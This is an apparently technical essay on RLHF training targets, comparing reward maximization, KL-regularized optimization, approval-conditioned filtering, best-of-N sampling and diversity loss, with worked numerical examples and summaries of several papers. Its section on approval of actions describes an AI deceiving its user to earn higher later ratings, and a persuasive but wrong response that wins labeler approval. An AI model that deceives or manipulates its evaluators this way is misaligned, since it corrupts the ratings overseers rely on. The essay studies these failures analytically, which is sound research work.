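Suppose the model samples A, A, B and D, and the rewards are their approval rates, .6, .6, .8 and .1. One common method subtracts a baseline from each response's reward, namely the average reward of the other three. Each A then gets +.10, B gets +.37 and D gets −.57. Adding 10 to every reward would also raise each baseline by 10 and leave these numbers unchanged, so the missing zero point doesn't matter here either. Lambert shows that subtracting a baseline that depends only on the prompt makes the updates less noisy without changing them on average.

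These updates approach the target indirectly. In a simplified model with one adjustable parameter per response, the average update to a response's parameter is proportional to the response's probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the current average reward. At the start, this product is .056 for B and .004 for E, which has the highest reward but makes up 1% of samples. Training therefore favours B at first. Once the average reward passes .80, E is the only response that training still makes more likely.

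Because sampling is slow, developers often make several updates with one batch of responses. The model changes with each update, so the later updates use responses from an outdated version. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that many early RLHF systems used, corrects for this by weighting each response by the ratio of its current probability to its probability when sampled. It also limits the effect of changes in this ratio, which keeps a single batch from moving the model too far.

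### Goals that carry over to new situations

Before language models, researchers who wanted to infer a reward often started from behaviour instead of ratings. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, study how to recover a reward function from optimal behaviour. They wanted the reward because they considered it "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", as quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*. For example, a record of a driver's steering is of little use on a road with different traffic, but a preference for avoiding collisions and staying in the right lane still applies.

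Abbeel and Ng (2004) turned this into a practical method in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They assumed that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as which lane the car is in and whether it has just hit another car. Their algorithm repeatedly finds weights under which the expert outscores every policy found so far by the widest margin, then computes the best policy for those weights. It stops when the margin is small enough.

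One experiment compared the method with direct imitation on a 128-by-128 grid where moves failed 30% of the time. The method approached the expert's performance after a few demonstrations, far fewer than the imitators needed. The comparison somewhat favors the method, because the simplest imitator moved at random on squares where it had not seen the expert, whereas a modern neural network would at least make an informed guess.

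They also taught a simulated car five driving styles, each from a two-minute demonstration. One style was to avoid collisions and prefer the right lane, and another was to hit as many cars as possible. The car learned all five. In the first, it spent about 60% of its time in the right lane, as the teacher had.

That close match supports Christiano's reading of the method. In Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, he argues that it uses a reward to imitate the expert and is not designed to do better. The method matches the expert's average on every feature, which guarantees equal performance whatever the true weights are. The learned policy therefore also copies any quirk that the features can measure. Abbeel and Ng do let a designer pick one policy from the list by hand, and that policy might happen to beat the expert.

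Christiano also describes a case where the method fails. In a video game, the human sometimes collects a star, which the AI cannot learn to do. The algorithm may then learn a reward for collecting stars, because this distinguishes the human's play from the AI's. The AI would then spend the game trying to get stars and score few points, even if it could have matched the human's score.

To outperform the expert, a system needs to know the expert's actual goal. Behaviour alone doesn't determine that goal, because many reward functions make the same behaviour optimal, a problem Ng and Russell call degeneracy. A reward of zero for everything, for example, makes any behaviour optimal. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, add that any inference also needs an assumption about how people's actions relate to what they want. A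 person who knocks over a stack of blocks 5% of the time is probably clumsy, but a system that assumes perfect skill would conclude that the person sometimes wants the blocks to fall.

Ratings avoid part of this problem because labelers judge the result directly. Christiano argues in Arbital's *Learn policies or goals?* that a system trained to earn high ratings can still benefit from inferring goals. In his example, someone who needs the approval of aliens could watch what they do, work out what they value, and help them get it. A system trained for approval could do the same, so it should eventually perform about as well as one that infers goals directly. It would need only a few ratings to confirm that people approve of actions that lead to what they want, and could learn the rest from ordinary observation. It could also depart from its estimate of someone's goals when it expected that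 person to object.

This argument assumes that the system is capable enough to discover the strategy, or that its developers give it a good method for inferring goals. If either is true, the transferability of goals is a reason to maximize ratings too.

### Averaging over people who disagree

Even a perfectly estimated reward may be a poor thing to maximize, because it usually combines the judgments of many labelers, and their average may not match what any of them wants.

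Suppose half the labelers are experts and half are beginners, and they judge three explanations of the same idea.

| Explanation | Experts approve | Beginners approve | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 90% | 20% | 55% |
| Simple | 20% | 90% | 55% |
| In between | 60% | 60% | 60% |

The maximizer always gives the in-between explanation, which is nobody's favourite. If the base model gives all three explanations equally often, a model conditioned on approval gives each about a third of the time, so everyone sometimes gets their favourite.

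Comparisons can hide worse problems because they record which answer each labeler prefers, but not how strongly. If 80 of 100 labelers slightly prefer an answer with a joke and the other 20 find the joke deeply hurtful, the answer with the joke still earns 1.4 points more than the plain one.

A defender of maximizing can reply that the problem is the averaging. If the prompt shows who is asking, the reward can depend on that. The maximizer then gives experts the technical explanation and beginners the simple one, and 90% of users approve. Conditioning on the same information gets 71% approval, because it still gives some people explanations that don't suit them. When the model can't tell who is asking, 60% of users approve of the maximizer's in-between explanation, while 57% approve of the mixture that conditioning produces.

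I think this reply works when people disagree because they need different things. It doesn't work when they disagree about what a model should tell everyone, such as how it should describe a contested political question. Someone then has to decide how much each view counts, and if one answer has even a small lead in the average, maximizing gives that answer to everyone.

### Preferences as evidence of an ideal model

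*Beyond RLHF* makes a more basic objection: the problem of learning from preferences does not mention rewards, so their maximization needs a justification. The paper instead assumes that there is an ideal language model, π*, and that labelers prefer response a to response b with probability

π*(a|x)^γ / (π*(a|x)^γ + π*(b|x)^γ).

In this version of the Bradley-Terry model, the reward r(x,y) equals γ × ln π*(y|x) plus a constant. Here π*(y|x) is the probability that the ideal model gives response y to prompt x, and γ (gamma) is a number the developer chooses, usually between 0 and 1. On this view, the reward reflects how often the ideal model would give each response, and the developer should reproduce those frequencies. If labelers choose B over A 73% of the time and γ is 1, the ideal model gives B 2.7 times as often as A. If γ is 0.5, it gives B 7.3 times as often.

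*Beyond RLHF* argues that standard RLHF cannot reach this ideal. As data grows, a developer should rely less on the penalty for moving away from the base model. But the model collapses to a single response if the penalty disappears, and never fully learns from the data if it stays. The paper proposes also rewarding the model for entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability. Under the paper's assumptions, the forward KL from the ideal model to the trained one then shrinks at least as fast as 1/n, where n is the number of comparisons.

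In practice, the correction made little difference. The researchers trained two small models to summarize Reddit posts and used GPT-4 to compare the summaries with ones written by people. GPT-4 chose the standard RLHF summaries 72% of the time for the smaller model and 82% for the larger. With the correction, the figures were 73% and 84%.

Defenders of reward maximization can reply that both approaches infer the same scores and differ only in how they use them. As γ approaches 0, the ideal model becomes the reward maximizer. Developers can't tell from the comparisons which γ is right, because for any γ there is an ideal model that would produce the same choices. A developer who prefers γ = 1 to a value near 0 is therefore relying on their own preference for variety rather than on the data.

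The assumption about labelers is also doubtful. If 27% of them chose A because they misread B, the ideal model would, under this assumption, reproduce their mistake. A response's probability also depends on how many ways there are to word it. Suppose the ideal model answers "tea" half the time and gives a longer explanation the other half, in 1,000 equally likely wordings. With γ = 1, labelers would have to prefer "tea" to any given explanation 99.9% of the time, even though the ideal model gives an explanation as often as it answers "tea".

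Matching the ideal model also doesn't protect against labelers' errors. If comparisons in the invented example follow from the approval rates as described above, the ideal model with γ = 1 gives E, the persuasive but wrong response, 71% of the time. The approval-conditioned distribution gives it 1.8% of the time because it keeps the base model's frequencies, which the ideal model ignores. But the paper's objection still has some force, because a majority preference for one response over another is a poor reason to give it every time if people also value variety.

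### Approval of an action and approval of its result

An AI that acts over many steps can also earn a high score by changing the person who gives it. Suppose an AI can either do honest work, which its user will later rate 7, or deceive the user and later get a 10. An AI that maximizes future ratings will deceive the user, even though the user would rate the plan to deceive 0 if asked about it today.

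Christiano's approval-directed agent uses the second kind of rating. Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction* describes it as taking the action that its human operator would consider best on reflection. The agent still maximizes a score, but the score is the operator's opinion of the action, and causing a favourable opinion later does not in itself raise it. If the operator wants the agent to shut down, for example, shutting down gets the highest score, even if the agent believes it would be more useful running.

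Judging an action should also be easier than judging a whole future. Suppose an AI must choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. The evaluator only has to judge which box is more likely to contain it, given the information available to the AI, and can do this without knowing where the diamond is.

In a 2025 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety, David Lindner discusses a training method called MONA. At each step, the AI gets a reward for the immediate outcome, which is often zero for intermediate steps, plus a reward for how much sense humans think the action makes in the long run. A step that sets up a later deception would earn nothing from the deception's success, and a human who understood the step would rate it poorly.

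Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, revived the idea of approval-directed agents in a March 2026 post. He suggests that human pride works in a similar way. In his example, Alex admires Hugh, who values honesty. Alex could win Hugh's approval by pretending to be honest, but imagining what Hugh would think of that plan makes it unpleasant, so Alex rejects it before acting. Byrnes takes this as a sign that approval direction is compatible with high intelligence, though people do sometimes deceive those they admire.

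Byrnes names two problems, both of which go back to a 2018 discussion by Abram Demski. The first is that a human can't inspect every plan. An AI might need billions or trillions of evaluations, many for plans in a form that no person could read. A learned model of the evaluator has to judge the plans instead, and its errors may lead the AI to choose plans that the real person would reject. A commenter on the post made the related point that if imagined approval drifts away from what is actually good, nothing corrects it.

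The second problem is the supervisor's limited competence. An AI inventing new technology may consider ideas that its supervisor doesn't understand, and a faithful model of the supervisor will have the same gaps in understanding. The AI can still use any idea that works if the supervisor judges only the finished result, but if the supervisor's opinion guides each step, it can block good ideas that the supervisor doesn't understand.

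Christiano proposes to address the second problem by having another approval-directed AI help the human evaluator, so that the evaluator's abilities grow with those of the system being judged. Byrnes considers that line of research a dead end and does not yet offer an alternative.

For a chatbot that gives a single response, approval direction changes very little. The evaluator has to read the response to judge it, and E is persuasive to anyone who reads it. Christiano acknowledges more generally that an AI that maximizes approval may choose actions that distort people's judgment as soon as people see them.

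## The compromise: maximize reward while staying close to the base model

Standard RLHF aims at neither pure imitation nor pure maximization. Its objective credits a model with the expected reward of its responses and charges it for moving away from the base model:

J(q) = Σ q(y|x) × r(x,y) − beta × KL(q || p0).

Here q is any distribution over responses to prompt x. In the invented example, the reward is the approval rate. A model that always gives E has a reward of .95, but its distance from the base model is 4.61, so with beta = 1 its total is −3.66. The base model has a reward of only .52 but no penalty, so its total is .52. With beta = .01, the penalty for always giving E falls to .05, and the total rises to .90, which is higher than the base model's .52.

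### Deriving the optimum

To find the distribution with the highest total, put both terms under one sum:

J(q) = −beta × Σ q × ln( q / (p0 × exp(r/beta)) ).

The expression p0 × exp(r/beta) would be a probability distribution if it added up to 1. Dividing by its total, Z_beta(x) = Σ p0 × exp(r/beta), makes it one:

p_beta(y|x) = p0(y|x) × exp(r(x,y)/beta) / Z_beta(x).

Substituting this into the sum gives

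J(q) = beta × ln Z_beta(x) − beta × KL(q || p_beta).

The first term is the same for every q. The second is never positive and is zero only when q equals p_beta, so p_beta is the unique KL-regularized optimum.

The same line also covers networks that cannot represent p_beta. Dymetman (2026) points out in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that the member of any restricted set with the highest J is the one with the smallest reverse KL to p_beta. It is easy to confuse this divergence, which the objective as a whole measures, with the penalty inside the objective, which measures the distance from the base model.

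Beta determines how much a difference in reward changes the relative probability of two responses. If one response's reward exceeds another's by beta, the optimum multiplies the ratio of their base probabilities by e, or about 2.7. Instead of choosing beta, a developer can set a limit on the divergence from the base model. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024) show in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* that the solution then has the same form, with beta set so that the divergence equals the limit.

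### Tuning as Bayesian inference

RLHF developers used the KL penalty before there was much agreement about why it was needed. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, argue that the penalty turns reward maximization into Bayesian inference. On their reading, the base model is a prior over texts, exp(r/beta) is the evidence from the reward, and p_beta is the posterior. Training a network to maximize J is then variational inference, a standard method that approximates a posterior by searching a limited family of distributions for the one with the smallest reverse KL to it.

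Korbak and colleagues conclude from two observations that RLHF works because it matches a distribution, not because it maximizes reward. First, language models trained to maximize reward without the penalty lose fluency and variety and start to repeat themselves. Second, methods that minimize some other divergence from a target, such as the forward KL, work about as well as RLHF even though they are not equivalent to reinforcement learning. In his later thesis, Korbak treats RLHF as a special case of distribution matching.

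The equivalence is an identity, so it can't settle which description is right. A developer who cares only about reward can accept the derivation and still regard the penalty as a safety margin, to be loosened as the reward model improves. They might add that anyone who wants varied answers should reward variety directly, since staying close to internet text is an odd way to get it. Korbak and colleagues consider tasks such as translation, where people may want only the best output. They reply that a full distribution still shows how uncertain the model is, and that the most probable output is often worse than one chosen using the whole distribution.

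They also concede that the Bayesian view gives little help in choosing beta. This is a gap, because in ordinary Bayesian inference the analyst does not choose how much weight to give the evidence.

### When the compromise equals imitation

p_beta equals the approval-conditioned distribution for one particular reward, the logarithm of the approval rate (r = ln s), with beta set to 1. Then exp(r/beta) is s, so p_beta is p0 × s, rescaled to add up to 1. The evidence is now an actual event, a labeler's approval, and beta = 1 counts it once. Korbak and colleagues use the same construction in an appendix, with the probability that a text is inoffensive.

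In this case, the objective equals the logarithm of the base model's overall approval rate, minus the reverse KL to the approval-conditioned distribution. In the example, that distribution scores ln .5225, or −0.65. The base model scores −0.89, and a model that always gives E scores −4.66.

So a developer who penalizes divergence from the base model and one who filters for approval can aim for the same target distribution. If their trained models differ, the difference comes from training, which reduces the reverse KL to the target for the first developer and the forward KL for the second.

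If r = ln s stays the same and beta is lowered to 1/n, the optimum is proportional to p0 × s^n, because exp(n × ln s) = s^n. This is also a conditional distribution. Suppose the developer shows each response to n labelers drawn at random and keeps it only if all of them approve. A response with approval rate s is kept with probability s^n, so by Bayes' rule the distribution of kept responses is also proportional to p0 × s^n.

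| Response | Base model | n = 1 | n = 4 | n = 10 | n = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: adequate | 50% | 57.4% | 39.4% | 9.6% | under 0.1% |
| B: good | 20% | 30.6% | 49.8% | 67.9% | 2.0% |
| C: excellent but unusual | 4% | 5.4% | 5.8% | 3.6% | under 0.1% |
| D: bad | 25% | 4.8% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| E: persuasive but wrong | 1% | 1.8% | 5.0% | 18.9% | 98.0% |

At n = 10, for instance, B's weight is .20 × .8^10 = .0215, and E's is .01 × .95^10 = .0060. The five weights add up to .0316, so B's share is 67.9% and E's is 18.9%.

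The bad response disappears almost immediately as n increases. B's share rises until n = 10, then falls as E's grows, and E overtakes B at n = 18. C never gets above 5.9%, because labelers approve both B and E more often. True quality rises and then falls as n increases, so the amount of optimization matters as much as the target.

Requiring ten labelers to approve a response, instead of one, mostly removes responses they disagree about. They disagree least about E, because most of them make the same mistake about it. Unanimity would be a stricter test if labelers' mistakes were unrelated.

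### Why s and ln s give different targets

A developer could just as well use the approval rate s as the reward instead of ln s. The two rank responses identically, so the pure maximizer is the same, but the KL-regularized optimum changes because it depends on how far apart the rewards are.

A reward model fitted to verdicts by logistic regression outputs the log-odds of approval, ln(s/(1 − s)), and one fitted to comparisons outputs scores on the same kind of scale. With beta = 1, a log-odds reward multiplies each base probability by the odds of approval, which are 4 for B and 19 for E.

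| Reward | Share of D, beta = 1 | Share of E, beta = 1 | Share of E, beta = .1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| s | 15.9% | 1.5% | 13.7% |
| ln s | 4.8% | 1.8% | 18.9% |
| ln(s/(1 − s)) | 1.5% | 10.2% | over 99.999% |

The last row is closest to common practice, and it favours E by far the most. An approval rate of 95% is not much higher than 80%, but the odds of approval are almost five times as high, and a beta of 0.1 raises that ratio to the tenth power.

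Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, start from this problem. Their target is the base model's distribution conditioned on the response being good, with an exponent that sets the strength of the conditioning. They derive the reward that produces this target, which is the logarithm of the probability that the response is good. For a reward model trained on verdicts, this means converting the log-odds to a probability and taking its logarithm.

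Scores from comparisons need one more step, because they have no fixed zero point. Wang and colleagues choose a reference response for each prompt and call a response good if a labeler would prefer it to the reference. The reward becomes

u(x,y) = ln( 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x,y) − r_ref(x)))) ),

where r_ref(x) is the reference's score. Suppose one response beats the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9%. With the raw scores and beta = 1, the optimum favours the second by an extra factor of 10. With the transformed reward the factor is 1.01, which seems about right for two responses that are both almost sure to win.

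The transformation also changes the result when a developer adds rewards for several properties. Suppose one response has a 90% chance of counting as helpful and a 90% chance of counting as harmless, while another has chances of 45% and 99%. Their raw scores have equal sums. But if the two judgments are independent, the first response passes both tests 81% of the time and the second about 45%. The transformed rewards favour the first by the same ratio, a factor of 1.8, because adding logarithms multiplies probabilities. This is also why n approvals gave s^n.

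In experiments with a small version of Google's PaLM 2, Wang and colleagues found that the transformed rewards improved helpfulness and harmlessness together more than the raw rewards did at every level of divergence from the starting model. The results were judged by an evaluator not used in training.

The choice of reference still matters. They used a canned refusal for harmlessness, and for helpfulness a score that only about 15% of the starting model's responses exceed. In the invented example, with the odds of approval as Bradley-Terry strengths and B as the reference, E's share at beta = 1 is 3.1%, well below the 10.2% that the raw scores give it but still above 1.8%. A developer who picks a reference decides what counts as approval, just as one who picks a cut-off on a rating scale does.

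### Fixed verdicts

If verdicts are fixed and the reward is ln s, rejected responses get a reward of minus infinity, and the optimum is the filtered distribution for any beta. Developers can't train on a reward of minus infinity, so they use the verdict as the reward and a small beta to approximate the filtered distribution.

Without a penalty, all valid responses tie for the highest reward, so the target is undetermined. The penalty breaks the tie because, among all distributions that contain only valid responses, the filtered distribution has the smallest divergence from the base model. Any other given candidate therefore scores lower on the objective when beta is small enough. Dymetman notes that some recent work recommends dropping the penalty when training reasoning models, which would also remove the tie-breaker.

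With a verdict as the reward, exp(r/beta) is exp(1/beta) for a valid response and 1 for an invalid one. Tuning to the optimum therefore multiplies the odds of a valid response by exp(1/beta) and leaves the proportions among valid responses alone. If A₁ is the base model's share of valid responses and μ the share the developer wants, then

1/beta = ln( μ/(1 − μ) ) + ln( (1 − A₁)/A₁ ).

Dymetman calculates that 90% validity requires a beta of about 0.23 if the base model is right 10% of the time, and about 0.45 if it is right half the time. The corresponding KL divergences from the base model are 1.76 and 0.37. At full validity, the divergence would be −ln A₁, where A₁ is the base model's validity rate. That is 2.30 for the weaker base model and 0.69 for the stronger.

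The same beta therefore produces different shares of valid responses on different prompts. A beta that raises the share from 10% to 90% multiplies the odds of a valid response by 81. On a prompt where 1% of the base model's responses are valid, that beta raises the share to only 45%, while on a prompt where 50% are valid, it raises the share to almost 99%. Dymetman suggests first choosing the desired share of valid responses, then estimating A₁ from a batch of samples and solving for beta.

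His main theorem is that the optimum approaches the filtered distribution as beta goes to 0. The probability of each response converges, and both the total difference between the two distributions and the forward KL, KL(filtered || p_beta), go to 0. But the reverse KL, KL(p_beta || filtered), is infinite for every positive beta.

The model gives each valid response μ times its probability in the filtered distribution, so the forward KL is −ln μ. This is 0.11 at 90% validity and shrinks to zero as μ approaches 1. The reverse KL is infinite if the model gives nonzero probability to even one invalid response, because the filtered distribution gives that response zero probability.

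A language model gives every possible text a nonzero probability, so its reverse KL to the filtered distribution is always infinite, and training cannot reduce it. RLHF has to aim at p_beta instead. A developer who wants to aim at the filtered distribution can use the forward KL, as rejection-sampling fine-tuning does. Dymetman also argues, with support from a toy experiment, that if a network is unable to match the target, lowering beta can make the network collapse onto a few valid responses.

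As beta goes to 0, p_beta always tends to the base model conditioned on the highest available reward. With fixed verdicts, every valid response has the highest reward, so the limit is the filtered distribution. With the graded approval rates in the invented example, only E has the highest reward, so the limit is the reward maximizer.

### Repeated imitation

Repeated filtering and retraining leads to the same family of distributions. Each exact round multiplies the weights by s once more, so after n rounds the model is the optimum for r = ln s and beta = 1/n.

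Rounds also discard a much smaller share of samples than requiring unanimity does. In the example, ten labelers would all approve only 3.2% of the base model's responses. With ten rounds, labelers approve 52% of samples in the first round, 65% in the second, and a larger share in each later round.

Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, shows that even the first round solves a problem of maximizing reward under a limit. The limit uses the chi-squared divergence,

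χ²(q || p0) = Σ p0 × (q/p0 − 1)²,

which penalizes large increases in rare responses more severely than KL does. The data set its size. In the example, one exact round moves the model by a chi-squared divergence of 0.242 and raises the approval rate from 52.25% to 64.9%, an increase of 24.2%. The two figures always agree, and no other distribution within the same distance of the base model has a higher approval rate.

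An exact round therefore can't lower the approval rate, though it may barely raise it. In Russo's example, the model initially picks equally often between two options that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time. One round closes only 1% of the gap to always choosing the better option, and the model would need 110 rounds to choose it 90% of the time.

Repeated filtering does eventually maximize reward. *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2021) proves this for a reinforcement learning method with an equivalent update, assuming that the learner can represent any policy. *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* (Brun and Sun, 2026) adds bounds on the number of rounds. When a model makes a single choice, the bound depends on how often the base model makes the best choice and how much better that choice is than the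 second best. "Best" means the best choice that the base model ever makes, since filtering can't raise a probability of zero. In the invented example, the bound guarantees an approval rate within one percentage point of E's 95% after 54 rounds, but it actually takes 33.

Developers can arrive at this compromise without intending to. Users of image generators often get several pictures per request and keep the one they like. The kept pictures end up online, where developers collect them to train the next generator. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) models this as a loop. The generator draws K samples, a user picks one with probability proportional to exp(r), and the next generator learns from the picks. In the limit of large K, each round multiplies the old probabilities by exp(r) and rescales them.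 After t rounds, the result is the KL-regularized optimum with beta = 1/t, even though nobody has estimated a reward or run reinforcement learning.

When K, the number of samples per request, is small, each round has a milder effect because it can make an image at most K times as likely. But for any K above 1, repeated rounds concentrate the probability on the highest-reward images that the first generator could produce.

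Ferbach and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. In each round they generated 50,000 images, kept 2,500 by simulated choices, and retrained. When the reward was a classifier's probability that the image showed an airplane, the generator collapsed to airplanes within ten rounds. A second reward was the classifier's probability for the most likely class. This reward was not designed to favour any class, but the classifier gave higher probabilities for some classes than for others, and the mix of classes grew steadily more uneven.

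Real photographs had much the same effect as a KL penalty. When they made up two thirds of the training data, the classes stayed roughly balanced while the average reward rose and then levelled off. The theory guarantees a limit on drift for smaller curated shares. If users choose among four images and a fifth of the training data is curated, the KL divergence from the original distribution never exceeds ln 4 (about 1.39), however many rounds follow.

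All of these results assume that people's preferences stay fixed. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) instead lets users' preferences shift with what the generator shows them. The loop can then settle on a different outcome, and the preferences can drift. If they do, s is no longer fixed, so the formula that raises it to the nth power doesn't apply.

### Best-of-N sampling

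A developer can also apply pressure without any training. Best-of-N sampling draws N responses from the base model and returns the one with the highest reward. Let F(y) be the probability that a base response scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores strictly lower. All N samples score no higher than y with probability F(y)^N, and all score strictly lower with probability F⁻(y)^N. If no two responses have equal rewards, the chance of returning y is therefore

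F(y)^N − F⁻(y)^N,

a formula that Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive. In the example, 99% of base responses score below E, so best-of-4 returns E with probability 1 − .99^4, or 3.9%. It returns B 57.1% of the time, A 31.3%, C 7.3% and D 0.4%.

When each response is rare, as long texts usually are, the formula is very nearly N × p0 × F^(N−1). This has the same form as p0 × s^n, except that the approval rate s is replaced by F, the probability that the response beats a fresh sample from the base model. Best-of-N is thus the base model conditioned on N − 1 such wins, or equivalently the KL-regularized optimum for the reward ln F with beta = 1/(N − 1).

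Because F depends only on rank, the size of E's lead makes no difference. No response can become more than N times as likely as before. With N = 40, E's share is 33%, compared with 98% after forty rounds of filtering.

For years researchers gave the KL divergence between best-of-N and the base model as exactly

ln N − (N − 1)/N.

Beirami and colleagues prove that this formula is only an upper bound. If the base model has two equally likely responses, the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, while the formula grows without limit as N increases. In the example with N = 4, the formula gives 0.64 and the true value is 0.53. *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) extends the bound to more realistic rewards and shows that it is exact when rewards vary continuously and no two responses have the same reward. The formula is therefore a good approximation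 for long responses, unless N is so large that the same response is sampled twice.

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) notes that such a bound doesn't show how close best-of-N comes to the KL-regularized optimum. Yang and colleagues show that best-of-N and this optimum become equivalent as responses grow longer, with N equal to the exponential of the KL budget. Their proof assumes that the model draws each token independently and that the reward is a sum over tokens, but neither assumption holds for real language models. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) also relies on strong assumptions to derive an approximate beta for each N. Increasing N from 100 to 10,000 lowers this beta by only about a third.

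The small example behaves much as these results suggest. With s as the reward, the KL-regularized optimum has the same divergence from the base model as best-of-4 when beta is about 0.144. Its approval rate is then 73.6%, compared with 73.3% for best-of-4. Two distributions can be very close in KL and still differ a good deal on a rare response. Here the KL divergence between them is only 0.016, but the optimum gives E 7.5% of the time, almost twice as often as best-of-4.

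Best-of-N's drawback is that it has to generate N samples for every answer. *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (2024) avoids most of that computation by training a network to imitate the best-of-N distribution, again by minimizing the reverse KL. In its experiments on controlled generation and summarization, the resulting models did better than ones trained on the standard RLHF objective, but not as well as best-of-N itself.

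## Which target keeps more diversity

If training always reached its target, the approval-conditioned distribution would keep more diversity than the reward maximizer. With fixed verdicts, even the KL-regularized optimum approaches the filtered distribution as beta shrinks, so reinforcement learning with a small penalty should keep nearly all of the base model's valid answers. In practice, models trained this way often repeat the same few answers. Some researchers attribute this to the way training approximates the target, and others say the target was never very diverse.

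Much of the evidence comes from tasks where a program can check the answers. Researchers let a model attempt each problem many times and report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. Suppose one model has a 10% chance of solving any problem on each attempt, while another always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the rest. The second model is far better on a single attempt, but with 16 attempts the first solves about 81% of the problems and the second still solves 60%. A model that keeps making the same attempt gains nothing from more tries, so pass@k at large k can reveal a loss of variety.

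### Filtering proofs in Lean

Kruszewski and colleagues compared ways of training towards the filtered distribution. They started with a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned to write Lean proofs. They held out 200 of 10,000 solvable problems for testing, trained on the rest, and then sampled 256 proofs for each test problem.

To move gradually between the forward and reverse KL, they used the alpha-divergences:

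D_α(model, target) = (1 − Σ model^α × target^(1−α)) / (α(1 − α)).

This divergence becomes the forward KL as alpha approaches 0 and the reverse KL as alpha approaches 1. One of the paper's illustrations has three possible responses, of which the second is invalid, and the target splits its probability evenly between the first and third.

| Model (valid, invalid, valid) | α → 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.9 |
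|---|---|---|---|
| 33%, 34%, 33% | 0.42 | 0.75 | 3.47 |
| 80%, 10%, 10% | 0.57 | 0.58 | 1.33 |

The even-handed model is closer to the target at low alpha, although a third of its responses are invalid, and the lopsided model is closer when alpha is 0.5 or above. Kruszewski and colleagues prove that the divergence is the sum of a penalty for invalid responses and a term for wrong proportions among the valid ones. As alpha approaches 1, only the penalty grows without limit, so the divergence depends almost entirely on how often a model gives invalid responses.

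During training, each correct proof gets a weight of (target probability / current probability)^(1−α). If the model gives a correct proof a hundredth of its target probability, the weight is 100 at α = 0, 10 at α = 0.5 and 1.005 at α = 0.999. Training with high α is therefore close to ordinary reinforcement learning, which weights every correct proof equally. Lowering α gives more weight to correct proofs whose probability is below target.

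They compared these models with models trained by GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples several answers to each prompt and scores each against the group's average.

| Training | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 55.3% | 86.5% |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 70.0% | 81.0% |
| GRPO, beta = 0.1 | 60.7% | 87.0% |
| α = 0.25 | 62.0% | 88.5% |
| α = 0.9 | 67.0% | 86.0% |
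| α = 0.999 | 71.7% | 81.5% |

GRPO without a penalty did much better than the base model on the first attempt, but the base model had overtaken it by 16 attempts. Alpha = 0.25 gave the best pass@256 of any method tested. Alpha = 0.999 matched reinforcement learning on the first attempt and lost about as much coverage.

The proofs also became more alike. On one problem, the model trained with GRPO wrote 16 identical proofs. The entropy of the model's choice of tactics, the commands that make up a Lean proof, fell from 2.81 to 1.64 with GRPO, but only to 2.65 with alpha = 0.25. GRPO made many moderately difficult problems easy, but the model then failed all 256 attempts at some other problems that the base model had sometimes solved. With alpha = 0.25, this happened on only three problems.

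Kruszewski and colleagues conclude that the filtered distribution is a sound target and that the reverse KL causes the loss of diversity. Their results support the first claim better than the second. The GRPO model that lost the most coverage had no KL penalty, so nothing directed it towards the filtered distribution. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, reinforcement learning minimizes a reverse KL only when the penalty is part of the objective.

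The run with beta = 0.1 is a fairer test. That beta multiplies the odds of a valid proof by e^10, or about 22,000, so its target is almost exactly the filtered distribution. Although this run used the reverse KL, it solved 174 of the 200 problems within 256 attempts, compared with 177 for alpha = 0.25 and 173 for the base model. A difference of three problems is weak evidence that the order of the KL matters.

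None of the trained models came close to the target. A model that matched the filtered distribution would write only valid proofs, so it would solve every problem the base model can ever solve on its first attempt. Training therefore introduces the trade-off between pass@1 and pass@256, which the target doesn't have.

The researchers acknowledge that they tested only one task and one base model, and that training with alpha of about 0.5 or less was unstable unless they capped the weights. They can't say why the divergences produce different models. Each divergence may have a different best compromise when the network can't match the target, or each may lead training along a different path. They suggest starting with a low alpha and raising it gradually. If the resulting model were more diverse than one trained at high alpha throughout, that would show that the path matters.

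### Three tokens and 27 sequences

Dymetman studies the problem in an example small enough to calculate exactly. A model writes three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, so there are 27 possible sequences. A sequence is valid if its first and last tokens match, as they do in nine of the 27. The base model produces a valid sequence about 35% of the time.

The trained model is a bigram model, which chooses each token based only on the one before it. It has no access to the first token when it chooses the last, so it can't represent the filtered distribution. Dymetman trained it on the verdicts with a KL penalty, using a range of betas.

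| 1/beta | Most likely sequences |
|---|---|
| 2 | 000 (37%), with the rest spread widely |
| 5 | 000 (63%), 111 (20%), 222 (14%) |
| 10 | 000 (97%) |
| 100 | 000 (99.6%) |

At 1/beta = 5, three sequences have 97% of the probability. All three repeat a single token, because a bigram model can learn to copy the previous token. The other six valid sequences make up about 49% of the filtered distribution, but the trained model rarely produces them. From 1/beta = 10 upwards, it produces 000 almost every time. Dymetman found the same pattern with eight different random base models.

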